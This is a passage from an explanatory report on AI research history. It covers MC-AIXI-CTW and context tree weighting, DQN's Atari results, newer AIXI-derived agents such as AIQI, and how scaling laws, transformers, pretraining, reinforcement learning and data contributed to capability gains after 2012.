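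Exact planning examines every possible future. In the team's version of Pacman, the agent has four actions and receives a 16-bit observation, so looking four steps ahead could mean examining 2^72 futures, or about 5 × 10^21, even before counting different rewards. MC-AIXI-CTW typically sampled 500. It builds up a tree of possible futures by repeating these steps:

1. Starting from the present, it follows the tree of futures it has already sampled. At each point it picks a promising action and draws the resulting observation and reward at random from its model of the environment.
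2. When it reaches a point outside the tree, it adds that point.
3. It plays out the rest of the simulated future with random actions, up to a fixed number of steps.
4. It adds up the rewards and updates the average for every point it passed through.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average reward. In the first step, the search picks the action with the highest score, which is the action's average reward so far, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, plus a bonus of C√(log T / n). T is the number of visits to that point in the tree, n is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and C is a constant set by the programmer. Suppose C is 1, and the search has tried one action ten times with an average of 0.6 and another twice with an average of 0.3. The bonuses are about 0.50 and 1.11, so the second action has the higher score, 1.41 against 1.10, and the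 search tries it again. Its bonus shrinks with repeated tries, and if its rewards stay low, the search goes back to the first action.

Programs that played the board game Go had already used this kind of tree search with great success. With enough simulations, its estimates converge on the values that exact planning would give for the same model of the environment, so in principle it loses little accuracy. However, 500 simulations can miss a rare disaster.

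### Learning with context trees

Context tree weighting, which replaces Solomonoff's mixture of all programs, gives up much more because it uses only models that predict the next bit from the last few bits. One such model might assign probability 0.9 to the next bit being 0 after a 1, and probability 0.2 after a 0. Another might use the last two bits in some cases and only the last one in others. Each model is a tree whose branches correspond to recent bits, and the programmer sets its maximum depth D, the largest number of recent bits a model can use.

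The models learn their probabilities by counting. If a context has come up before, followed a times by 0 and b times by 1, the estimate for another 1 is

(b + ½) / (a + b + 1)

With no data the estimate is ½. After one 0, the estimate for another 0 rises to ¾, and after two to 5/6.

Consider the sequence 01010101, preceded by a 1 that serves only as context. If D is 1, there are two models. One ignores context and keeps a single pair of counts. Because zeros and ones alternate, it never predicts them well. It gives the eight bits probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2, 3/8, 1/2, 5/12, 1/2 and 7/16, whose product is 35/32768. The other model keeps separate counts for what follows a 1 and what follows a 0. The four bits that follow a 1 are all 0s, and their combined probability is 1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 × 7/8 = 35/128. The four bits that follow a 0 are all 1s and have the same combined probability, so this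 model gives the whole sequence a probability of (35/128)².

| Model | Weight before | Probability of the eight bits | Weight after | Chance that the next bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 1/2 | 35/32768 ≈ 0.0011 | 1.4% | 50% |
| One-symbol context | 1/2 | (35/128)² ≈ 0.0748 | 98.6% | 90% |

The second model gave the data 70 times the probability that the first did, so with equal starting weights it ends up with 70/71 of the total weight. The mixture then predicts another 0 with a probability of about 89%. As in Solomonoff induction, the better model comes to dominate the mixture without a separate step to select it.

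With deeper trees, the starting weights favour simpler models. Each model has a code that describes the shape of its tree, and the model's weight halves with every extra bit in the code, as a program's weight does in Solomonoff's theory.

The number of models grows roughly as 2^(2^D), where D is the maximum tree depth. There are 5 models when D is two, 677 when it is four, and 458,330 when it is five. Context tree weighting keeps one full tree that contains all the others, with a pair of counts at every node, so it never has to list them. At each node it averages the probability from that node's own counts with the product of the results from the two branches below. The result at the top is exactly the weighted sum over all the models. A new bit affects only the nodes along one path, so an update takes time proportional to D rather than to the number of models.

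To use this predictor in an agent, Veness and colleagues wrote observations and rewards as strings of bits and gave each bit its own tree. The agent uses its actions as context for these predictions but does not predict the actions themselves.

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, a shorter account of the same agent, that AIXI's generality "can be largely preserved". This is hard to accept. A very short program can print the sequence 1, 0, 1, 00, 1, 000 and so on, where each run of zeros is one longer than the last, so Solomonoff's predictor would soon learn it. But once the runs are longer than D, a context tree can't predict when the next 1 is due, because the context it uses contains only zeros. The agent is general in another sense, since the same code runs on any task that a programmer can encode in bits. The team also proved that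 it predicts well whenever the next observation depends only on a fixed number of recent steps, provided the tree is deep enough.

The approximation also lost AIXI's built-in exploration. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead rarely sees the benefits of trying something unfamiliar, so the team made theirs choose some actions at random. In Pacman, it at first chose almost every action at random, and the random share took about 69,000 moves to halve.

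### Nine small tasks

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine tasks: two mazes, a 4 × 4 grid, two versions of a puzzle about a tiger, noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, a poker game with three cards, and Pacman. They used one workstation with two quad-core processors and 24 gigabytes of memory.

In the tiger puzzle, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. Opening the door with the gold earns 10 points, and opening the one with the tiger loses 100. The agent can also give up one point to listen, which gives the tiger's true position 85% of the time. After listening once, opening the door reported to be safe loses 6.5 points on average. If the agent listens twice and both reports agree, they are right about 97% of the time, and opening that door gains about 6.7 points on average. A good player therefore keeps listening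 until the evidence is strong enough. The agent had to work all this out from the numbers it received.

The resources it needed for near-optimal play varied widely.

| Task | Moves of experience | Simulated futures per move | Search time per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 seconds |
| Three-card poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 seconds |

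In noughts and crosses, the opponent moved at random. In poker, the opponent played a strategy that limits any player in the agent's seat to an average of at most 1/18 of a chip per round. The agent came close to that limit after five million moves, which is a lot of practice for a game with a three-card deck.

The team also ran two rival learning algorithms on every task except Pacman. U-Tree, from the 1990s, splits the agent's history into distinct situations when a statistical test suggests that the split would help predict reward. Active-LZ uses a different compression method and, like MC-AIXI-CTW, has theoretical guarantees. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both on every task. Active-LZ learned much more slowly and could not run noughts and crosses in reasonable time, because it has to go through all 19,683 possible ways to fill the board on every move. U-Tree did well on most tasks but slowed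 down as its history grew. The team found no public version of U-Tree, so they wrote their own and tuned its settings for each task. They acknowledged that their agent usually needs more computation per move than its rivals, which act on stored estimates without searching.

The team also tried replacing the tree search with a crude planner that tries each action, continues at random and averages the results. On seven of the eight smaller tasks, the crude planner did about as well as the tree search or only slightly worse. The exception was the extended tiger puzzle, in which the agent sits on a chair and has to listen before it stands up and opens a door. The tree search averaged 3.97 points per move on this puzzle, while the crude planner lost an average of 0.97. The team attributed the similar scores on the other tasks to its modest choice of tasks, where an accurate model mattered more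 than planning several steps ahead. Most of the good results are therefore evidence for context tree weighting and provide little evidence about the planning half of AIXI.

### What the Pacman agent learned

Pacman was the hard case, with about 10^60 possible states. The maze and the four ghosts came from the arcade game, but the agent never saw the screen. A person had already reduced the picture to 16 bits of relevant information. They encoded which neighbouring squares were walls, whether a ghost or food was in a direct line of sight, roughly how close the nearest food was, and whether the agent had eaten a power pill.

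The agent learned not to run into walls, to look for food and to flee from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, when they are harmless, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in view. Its short memory is a likely cause of the erratic behavior. Each move takes up 26 bits of history, including the action and the reward. The trees used only the last 96 bits, which is less than four moves, and halfway along an empty corridor those moves all look alike.

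Scores rose both with more experience and with more simulations per move, and this was the authors' main reason for optimism. They also had specific improvements in mind:

- A program could combine two mixtures of models into a larger one without losing the theoretical guarantees, so the range of models could grow piece by piece.
- The trees could branch on any yes-or-no question about the past, in place of the most recent bits.
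- Simulated futures could follow moves that the agent had learned to expect, in place of random ones. A first trial of this helped in one of the mazes.
- The search could run on many processors at once, and a prototype on four to eight cores gave promising results.

They acknowledged that the agent's main limitation is that it does badly wherever no tree of limited depth predicts well, and that it needs a prohibitive amount of experience if the tree has to be large. They wrote that it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or audio.

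### Hutter's arcade forecast

In February 2012, Hutter made his forecast about MC-AIXI-CTW and the hundreds of other arcade games. He wrote that "it would be sensational if a single algorithm could learn them all" by trial and error alone, and he expected virtual worlds to come next and then some real-world problems. Although he gave no date, his forecast can be tested more clearly than most claims in this literature because it names both a concrete achievement and the method that would bring it about.

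*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) reported the first large step towards that achievement less than two years later. The work came from DeepMind, which Legg had co-founded. The program, called the deep Q-network (DQN), learned to play seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console, from the picture and the score.

DQN estimates the value of each action directly. It shrinks the last four frames to 84 × 84 pixel greyscale images and passes them through a neural network. The first layers are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the whole image, so a filter that responds to a ball responds wherever the ball is. The network outputs an estimate, for each joystick action, of the total future reward after taking that action, with later rewards counting for less.

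During training, the program compares each estimate with what happened next. Suppose the network values a move at 5. The move earns 1 point, the best move on the following screen has an estimated value of 6, and the program multiplies the value of future points by 0.9 per step. A better estimate for the first move is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so gradient descent adjusts the weights to bring the output closer to 6.4. This rule, called Q-learning, dates from 1989. The program usually takes the move with the highest estimate and otherwise picks one at random.

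Consecutive frames are nearly identical, and a player who keeps moving left sees only the left side of the screen. Training on frames in the order they arrive can therefore make the network unstable. DQN stores its last million experiences and trains on random samples from them, a technique called experience replay. In later tests, performance fell severely when the developers switched experience replay off, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*.

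The same network design and learning algorithm were used for all seven games, with only one setting changed for one game. The table gives average scores. The earlier learner is the better of two systems that used hand-designed features, and the human is an expert who had practiced each game for about two hours.

| Game | Random play | Best earlier learner | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
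| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat the human expert on three games but scored far lower on Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, which according to Mnih and colleagues require long-term strategy. A system that evolves networks, using a hand-built object detector, also had a higher best score than DQN on Space Invaders.

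In 2015 DeepMind published results for 49 games in the journal *Nature*. This version of DQN calculated its training targets with an older copy of the network, updated only occasionally, so that the targets did not shift with every adjustment. According to Papernotes' *Nature DQN*, it beat earlier learning methods on 43 games and reached at least 75% of the human score on 29. On this scale, random play is 0% and a professional games tester's score is 100%. By the same formula, the 2013 scores would be 560% for Breakout and 6% for Seaquest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) overstates the result by describing DQN as exceeding human performance on the 29 games, since the threshold was 75%. DQN scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points.

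### Why the network got there first

Hutter was right that a single algorithm could learn many arcade games by trial and error, and the first evidence came quickly, though the achievement was smaller than the one he described. DeepMind trained a new network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on one game could not play another well. The textbook reports that by 2020 a system had succeeded on 57 games, using a controller to adjust how it learned each one. The separate training counts only slightly against Hutter, because he had asked for one algorithm and did not specify that one trained player should master every game.

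He was wrong about the method. DQN has no model of its environment, mixture of hypotheses, explicit preference for simple ones or search through possible futures, so calling it a variant of MC-AIXI-CTW would be a stretch. Mnih and colleagues started from TD-Gammon, a program that had taught itself backgammon with a small neural network about twenty years earlier, and they cited nothing on AIXI.

The way the two systems handle unfamiliar situations explains much of the difference. A context tree keeps separate counts for each context. If one pixel moves, the tree may have no counts for the new context and must rely on what it learned from shorter ones. At eight bits per pixel, one shrunken Atari frame takes up about 56,000 bits, nearly 600 times the length of the Pacman agent's context. A convolutional network treats similar pictures similarly, so what it learns about a ball in one corner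 helps with a ball in another. AIXI doesn't have the context tree's problem because its mixture includes short programs that describe moving balls, but context trees left those programs out to make the calculation fast.

DQN also used a lot of computing power. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) describes the standard set-up as a network with about 1.5 million weights, trained on each game for 200 million frames. That is about 39 days of continuous play at the console's 60 frames per second, and the training took about a week on one graphics processor. Neither team compared the two agents directly, so hardware may explain some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain most of it, given what Veness and colleagues had already written about images.

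Another kind of theory had led researchers away from this approach. Mathematicians had shown in the 1990s that Q-learning's estimates can grow without limit when it is combined with a network. Mnih and colleagues report that most researchers then turned to simpler, linear methods, which had better guarantees. DQN had no guarantee of converging, but its estimates did not diverge in any of the experiments.

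The theory's researchers contributed more to this success than its equations did. David Silver co-wrote both the MC-AIXI-CTW paper and the DQN papers. Joel Veness helped build the Arcade Learning Environment, the software in which DQN learned to play, and he and Legg co-wrote the *Nature* paper. People who had worked on AIXI shared Hutter's interest in one agent for many tasks, and they used a neural network when it looked more promising.

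Context trees returned to Atari in 2016, when Marc Bellemare and colleagues at DeepMind used a relative of context tree weighting to help a deep Q-network explore. The tree model was used only to judge how unfamiliar a screen was, while the neural network chose the actions. The model estimated the probability of the current screen before and after learning from it once more, and a large rise meant the screen was new to it. The researchers converted the rise into an approximate count of earlier visits. For example, a rise from 2/10 to 3/11 gives a count of two, because simple counting would produce those estimates for a screen seen twice in ten frames. The agent received a bonus reward for screens with low counts. In Montezuma's Revenge, it reached 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, while the same agent without the bonus reached two.

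### AIXI-derived agents in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still cite the agent built by Veness and colleagues as an example of a practical approximation. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) does so, as do Genewein and colleagues, who call such approximations an active area of research. Genewein and colleagues also mention versions of AIXI that favour fast programs as well as short ones. These versions are computable but still impractical.

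Much of the newer theory is an attempt to avoid AIXI's exhaustive planning. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes one such agent, Self-AIXI, which keeps a mixture of possible policies and weights each by how well it predicts the agent's own actions. The agent uses the resulting forecast of its behaviour to estimate the value of each action. Under suitable assumptions, it eventually performs as well as AIXI.

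Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, drop the model of the environment. They observe that every established optimal agent in this theory relied on such a model, while most practical reinforcement learning does not, and that closing this gap had been an open problem. Their agent, AIQI, applies a Solomonoff-style mixture to the quantity that DQN estimates, the future reward after an action. At regular intervals, AIQI adds to its history the total reward that followed an earlier action, rounded to one of a few levels. It then predicts which level would follow each available action and takes the one with the highest expected total, except when it occasionally acts at random.

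Kim and Lee prove that AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible performance. The proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true odds of future reward given the agent's own behaviour, which is a demanding condition because that behaviour depends on the hypotheses. Unlike AIXI, AIQI may also conclude that an opening is bad if it learns from the record of a player who opens well and then blunders, because it doesn't take into account how a better player would have continued. Even so, the result gives theoretical support to a style of learning that DQN had made popular more than a decade earlier, whereas Hutter's programme was meant to proceed from theory to practice.

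Kim and Lee also built a runnable version with context tree weighting and compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on three of the 2010 tasks: rock-paper-scissors, three-card poker and the 4 × 4 grid. The new agent earned more reward for the same computing time because it does not simulate futures before each move. To keep the runs manageable, they limited the older agent to 40 simulations per move on the grid. They note that the older agent can perform optimally on all three tasks with orders of magnitude more computing power. They did not test either agent on Pacman.

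## What drove the gains in capability after 2012?

DeepMind's Atari player was an early result of a change that had begun in image recognition a year earlier. From then on, most of the large gains in AI came from training neural networks with far more computing power and data, and from a handful of designs and training methods that made use of both. None of these methods began as an approximation of AIXI, although several relied on older mathematics. Researchers still disagree about how much computing power, data and algorithms each contributed.

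### Image recognition on graphics chips

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a convolutional network with 60 million weights, in the annual ImageNet contest. Programs trained on 1.2 million hand-labelled photographs, then sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each. AlexNet missed the right label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry.

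AlexNet's main ingredients, convolutional networks and the standard way of training them, date from the 1980s, but its hardware was newer. The team trained it in five to six days on two graphics chips, which were developed for video games and do many simple calculations at once. They also replaced the usual S-shaped curve in each unit with a simpler rule that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In a trial on small images, a network with this rule reached a given error about six times as fast as one with the S-shaped curve.

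The team had no theorem for how many layers to use. They tried removing layers and found that losing any of the middle ones reduced accuracy by about two percentage points. They also wrote that all their experiments suggested the results would improve with faster chips and bigger datasets. Schmidhuber's own laboratory had a similar success in 2011, when its convolutional networks, also running on graphics chips, won a contest in reading traffic signs and did better than people. That work did not use his theory of optimal program search.

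Later refinements cut the computation needed to train an image-recognition network to AlexNet's level by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, according to an estimate cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025).

### The transformer

Before 2017 the usual network for language was the LSTM, the recurrent design that Schmidhuber favoured. An LSTM processes a text one word at a time, and each step depends on the one before, which leaves most of a graphics chip's capacity unused. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, which processes all the words of a training text at once.

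An operation called attention passes information directly from one word to another. In "The dog chased the ball because it was bored", the network has to connect "it" with "dog". For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To score a pair of words, it multiplies the query of one by the key of the other, entry by entry, and adds up the products. Suppose "dog" and "ball" are the only words being compared with "it", and they score 2 and 0. The network raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives "dog" a weight of e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, and "ball" a weight of 0.12. It then mixes the values of the two words in those proportions.

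This design used a small piece of theory. If the entries of a query and a key behave like independent random numbers with a variance of 1, the score for lists of length d has a variance of d. With 64 entries, typical scores would be around 8 or −8, and one word would often take nearly all the weight, which makes training difficult. The designers therefore divided every score by √d. They made most other choices, such as the number of parallel attention operations, by trying several values.

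The transformer scored 28.4 on a standard test of English-to-German translation, where scores measure overlap with human translations. The best earlier system had scored 26.4 and used more than three times as much computation in training. Later improvements to the design relied even less on theory. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's eight creators, tested several replacements for part of the network and found that some worked better. He offered no explanation, writing that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". Many later language models use one of these replacements.

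### Pretraining on internet text

People had to label every photograph in ImageNet. Text needs no labels, because a network can learn by predicting each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, and the text itself contains the right answer. Developers call this first, general stage "pretraining", and it allowed them to train networks on a large part of the internet.

OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights in 2019. GPT-3, a year later, had 175 billion and was trained on 300 billion tokens. It could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Given a few example sums, it answered every two-digit addition in OpenAI's test correctly, while a version with 13 billion weights got only about half right. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 86%, against 68% for the best earlier system. GPT-2 and GPT-3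 had nearly the same design, so most of the gain came from size and data.

The gains in capability after 2012 came mainly from engineering, guided by the observation that each larger model had done better than the last. OpenAI did not use any theory to deduce that a network trained to predict text would also learn arithmetic.

### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI turned this observation into a formula. They trained many language models of different sizes and found that the error fell along a smooth curve as the models, data or computing power grew. The equation they fitted to these measurements, called a scaling law, implied that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text.

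Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this advice in 2022. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with 16 billion weights, and fitted the following formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters (here, the weights) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the extra error from a finite model and finite data.

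The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The team used its findings to build Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. For Chinchilla the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28
≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of e^−1.94, or about one in seven. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, and the formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for it. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the two models needed about the same amount of computation, 5 to 6 × 10²³ operations. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad exam of school and professional subjects, compared with Gopher's 60%, because it used that computation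 to train a smaller model on more data.

The constants turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from DeepMind's published plots and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. DeepMind had also rounded the results too much. Because D, the number of training tokens, is so large, changing an exponent from 0.285 to 0.28 makes the data term about 15% bigger at 1.4 trillion tokens. The uncertainty ranges were also implausibly narrow, since they would have required over 600,000 training runs.

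| Constants | E | A | α | B | β | Parameter term | Data term | Loss for Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 1.69 | 406 | 0.34 | 411 | 0.28 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Refitted in 2024 | 1.82 | 482 | 0.35 | 2,085 | 0.37 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The new constants barely change the predicted loss, but they change the recommended split between model size and training data. When a fixed compute budget is split optimally, making the model 1% larger and the dataset 1% smaller should leave the predicted loss unchanged, so α times the parameter term must equal β times the data term. The published constants give 0.028 and 0.046 for these products, which implies that Chinchilla should have been smaller and trained on more text. The new constants give 0.028 and 0.027, which agrees with DeepMind's other two methods and with the model it built.

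DeepMind measured the exponents rather than deriving them from theory. Theory had suggested values of about a half for simplified cases, but the fit gave 0.34 and 0.28. The fitting procedure, described in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), starts a numerical search from each of 4,500 combinations of constants and keeps the best fit. Other teams have obtained different values. Gundlach and colleagues found that the reducible part of the loss falls with computing power at an exponent of 0.093, while Hoffmann's team at DeepMind found 0.154 using different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens. The form of the equation could also be improved, since *Skaling* (2026) reports an alternative that fits one large set of training runs slightly better. The practical conclusions are more robust than the constants, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds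 that they hold under three different ways of counting a model's parameters.

### Human judgements and checkable answers

A pretrained model continues text, which is often different from doing what a user asks. In 2022 OpenAI described how it had used human judgements to make a family of models called InstructGPT better at following requests. People first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked several of its answers to the same request, and a second network learned to give higher scores to the answers people preferred. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to produce answers with high scores.

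The scoring network relied on a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Under this model, a person will prefer an answer that scores 2 to one that scores 1 with a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1), or 73%. Training adjusts the scores until such probabilities match people's choices. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3, so this training mostly brought out abilities that pretraining had already produced.

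From 2024 developers also used reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding. OpenAI's o1, released in September of that year, writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It solved 74% of the problems on a US mathematics exam for strong high-school students, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed recipe for this kind of training:

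1. The model writes a group of answers, for example 16, to the same problem.
2. A program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, each correct answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.
4. Gradient descent makes the positive answers more likely and the negative ones less likely.

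This process raised an early version of DeepSeek's model from 16% to 71% on the same exam, without first training it to imitate worked solutions. DeepSeek also tried the kind of tree search that MC-AIXI-CTW used, but abandoned it because text allows far more continuations at each step than a board game does.

The gains from reinforcement learning barely show up in the pretraining loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) compares several models, and a Japanese summary of it, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), reports the figures. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 scored 137, although its loss was clearly lower than that of either model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.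 Some of the gap also comes from letting o3 compute for longer before it answers, an ability that reinforcement learning teaches.

### Dividing the credit

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same performance. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues, most of them at the research group Epoch AI, estimated that language-model training had become 22,000 times more efficient by this measure between 2012 and 2023, a factor of about 2.8 a year.

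Individual benchmarks wear out too quickly to track progress for long, so a later paper combined 38 of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each of 179 models a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. They then assumed that

C = k · ln F + b

where F is the number of operations in training, k is the benefit of extra computation, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. In three families of Meta's Llama models, each with a fixed recipe and several sizes, k averaged 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

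This estimate varies widely with the models used. One Llama family gives a factor of 4, another gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, and the team estimates that better algorithms and data would have added about 0.3 units a year with computing power held constant. By these central figures, algorithms and data account for slightly more than half of the gain, but their share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nine-tenths.

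In the same data, capability rises almost twice as fast from April 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The match is loose, because o1 appeared five months later. The test for such accelerations also gave false positives in 38% of simulated histories that had no acceleration.

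Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They switched off individual improvements in small transformers and measured how much more computation training then needed. Most improvements cut the computation by less than half. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, cut it by a factor of only 7.9 at this small scale, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. They found an explanation for the remaining gain by training models of increasing size. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from about 8 times at one level of performance to 29 times at a better one.

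When extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the results account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The team takes that amount of compute as the 2023 point on the trend for notable models, though the largest runs that year used far more. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7, and everything else 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the first two make up 88% of the gain. However, none of the team's models had more than 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude.

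Better data may explain more of the gains than these studies suggest. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what people call algorithmic progress is better training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the idea by pairing public model designs with public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models by a factor of 3.7. All the designs were transformers, so the comparison leaves out the largest improvement that Gundlach and colleagues found. The models were also small, and small models probably benefit more from careful selection of text because they can hold less of it.

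The estimates below differ partly because they measure different things. The last two include training after pretraining, where recent gains have been large. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives its figure as a best guess, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) counts only the most efficient model to reach each level of capability.

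| Source | What the estimate covers | Yearly fall in computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Pretraining of small transformers, 2019–2025 | 1.9 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023, extrapolated | 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark performance of leading models | 6 times |
| Epoch AI | All training | 10 times |
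| MIRI | All training, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations (about 300 times GPT-3's total) to train, fewer than outsiders had usually guessed. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, a striking judgement from someone who helped discover scaling laws. But Kaplan also described computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

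### When an algorithm pays off only at scale

These two statements are compatible. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, calls algorithms scale-dependent if they help little or not at all in small training runs and increasingly in larger ones. As a hypothetical example, a new design might halve the computation needed in a run of 10¹⁶ operations, and its advantage might double with every tenfold increase in scale. At 10²² operations, it would cut the computation needed by a factor of 128.

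If an old model used 10¹⁶ operations and a new one used 10²², the old design would need 128 × 10²² operations to match the new model, 128 million times what the old model used. If the developers had scaled up first and changed the design afterwards, hardware would account for a factor of a million and the algorithm for 128. If they had changed the design first, the algorithm would account for a factor of 2 and hardware for 64 million. Both accounts are correct. The gain can be attributed to scale, because the new design would have looked like a minor improvement without the larger machines, or to algorithms, because those machines would have achieved much less with the old design.

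A related problem is that estimates of algorithmic progress depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of transformers that get larger each year but keep the same modern design, so nothing new is invented after the first year. These models appear to gain 63% in algorithmic efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, but their gain over simpler transformers is a constant factor of 2, which means zero yearly progress.

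Computing power also helps researchers find better algorithms, since most ideas fail and only a training run shows which ones work. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the pace of progress as proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45, so doubling labour alone would speed up progress by 46%. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, the company's total spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that pays for serving customers, but a company whose individual training runs are fairly small can still depend on enormous amounts of hardware.

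### What formal theory contributed

Language models are trained to minimise a quantity that comes from information theory. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that a message to which a predictor gives probability p can be stored in about −log₂ p bits, so better prediction means shorter files. Hutter's contest for compressing Wikipedia relied on this equivalence between prediction and compression. Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 is equivalent to about 2.8 bits per token. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes modern AI as a set of methods for using what comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data.

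The theory of optimisation has a more mixed record. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro proved in 1951 that small, noisy corrections can converge on a solution if the steps shrink at a suitable rate. Their assumptions do not hold for deep networks, but the method still works. Adam, a popular version of gradient descent from 2014 that adjusts the step size for each weight, was published with a proof that it converges. In 2018 three researchers at Google found a mistake in the proof and constructed a simple problem on which Adam settles on a wrong answer. Developers kept using Adam because it trained their networks well.

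Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks depends more directly on a theorem. A program that marks an answer right or wrong does not indicate how to change each of the model's weights. Ronald Williams showed in 1992 that the designer does not need the program to provide this information. If the model samples answers at random, the designer can take the direction of weight change that would make each answer more likely and multiply it by that answer's reward. On average, this gives the direction that increases expected reward. DeepSeek's recipe elaborates on this rule.

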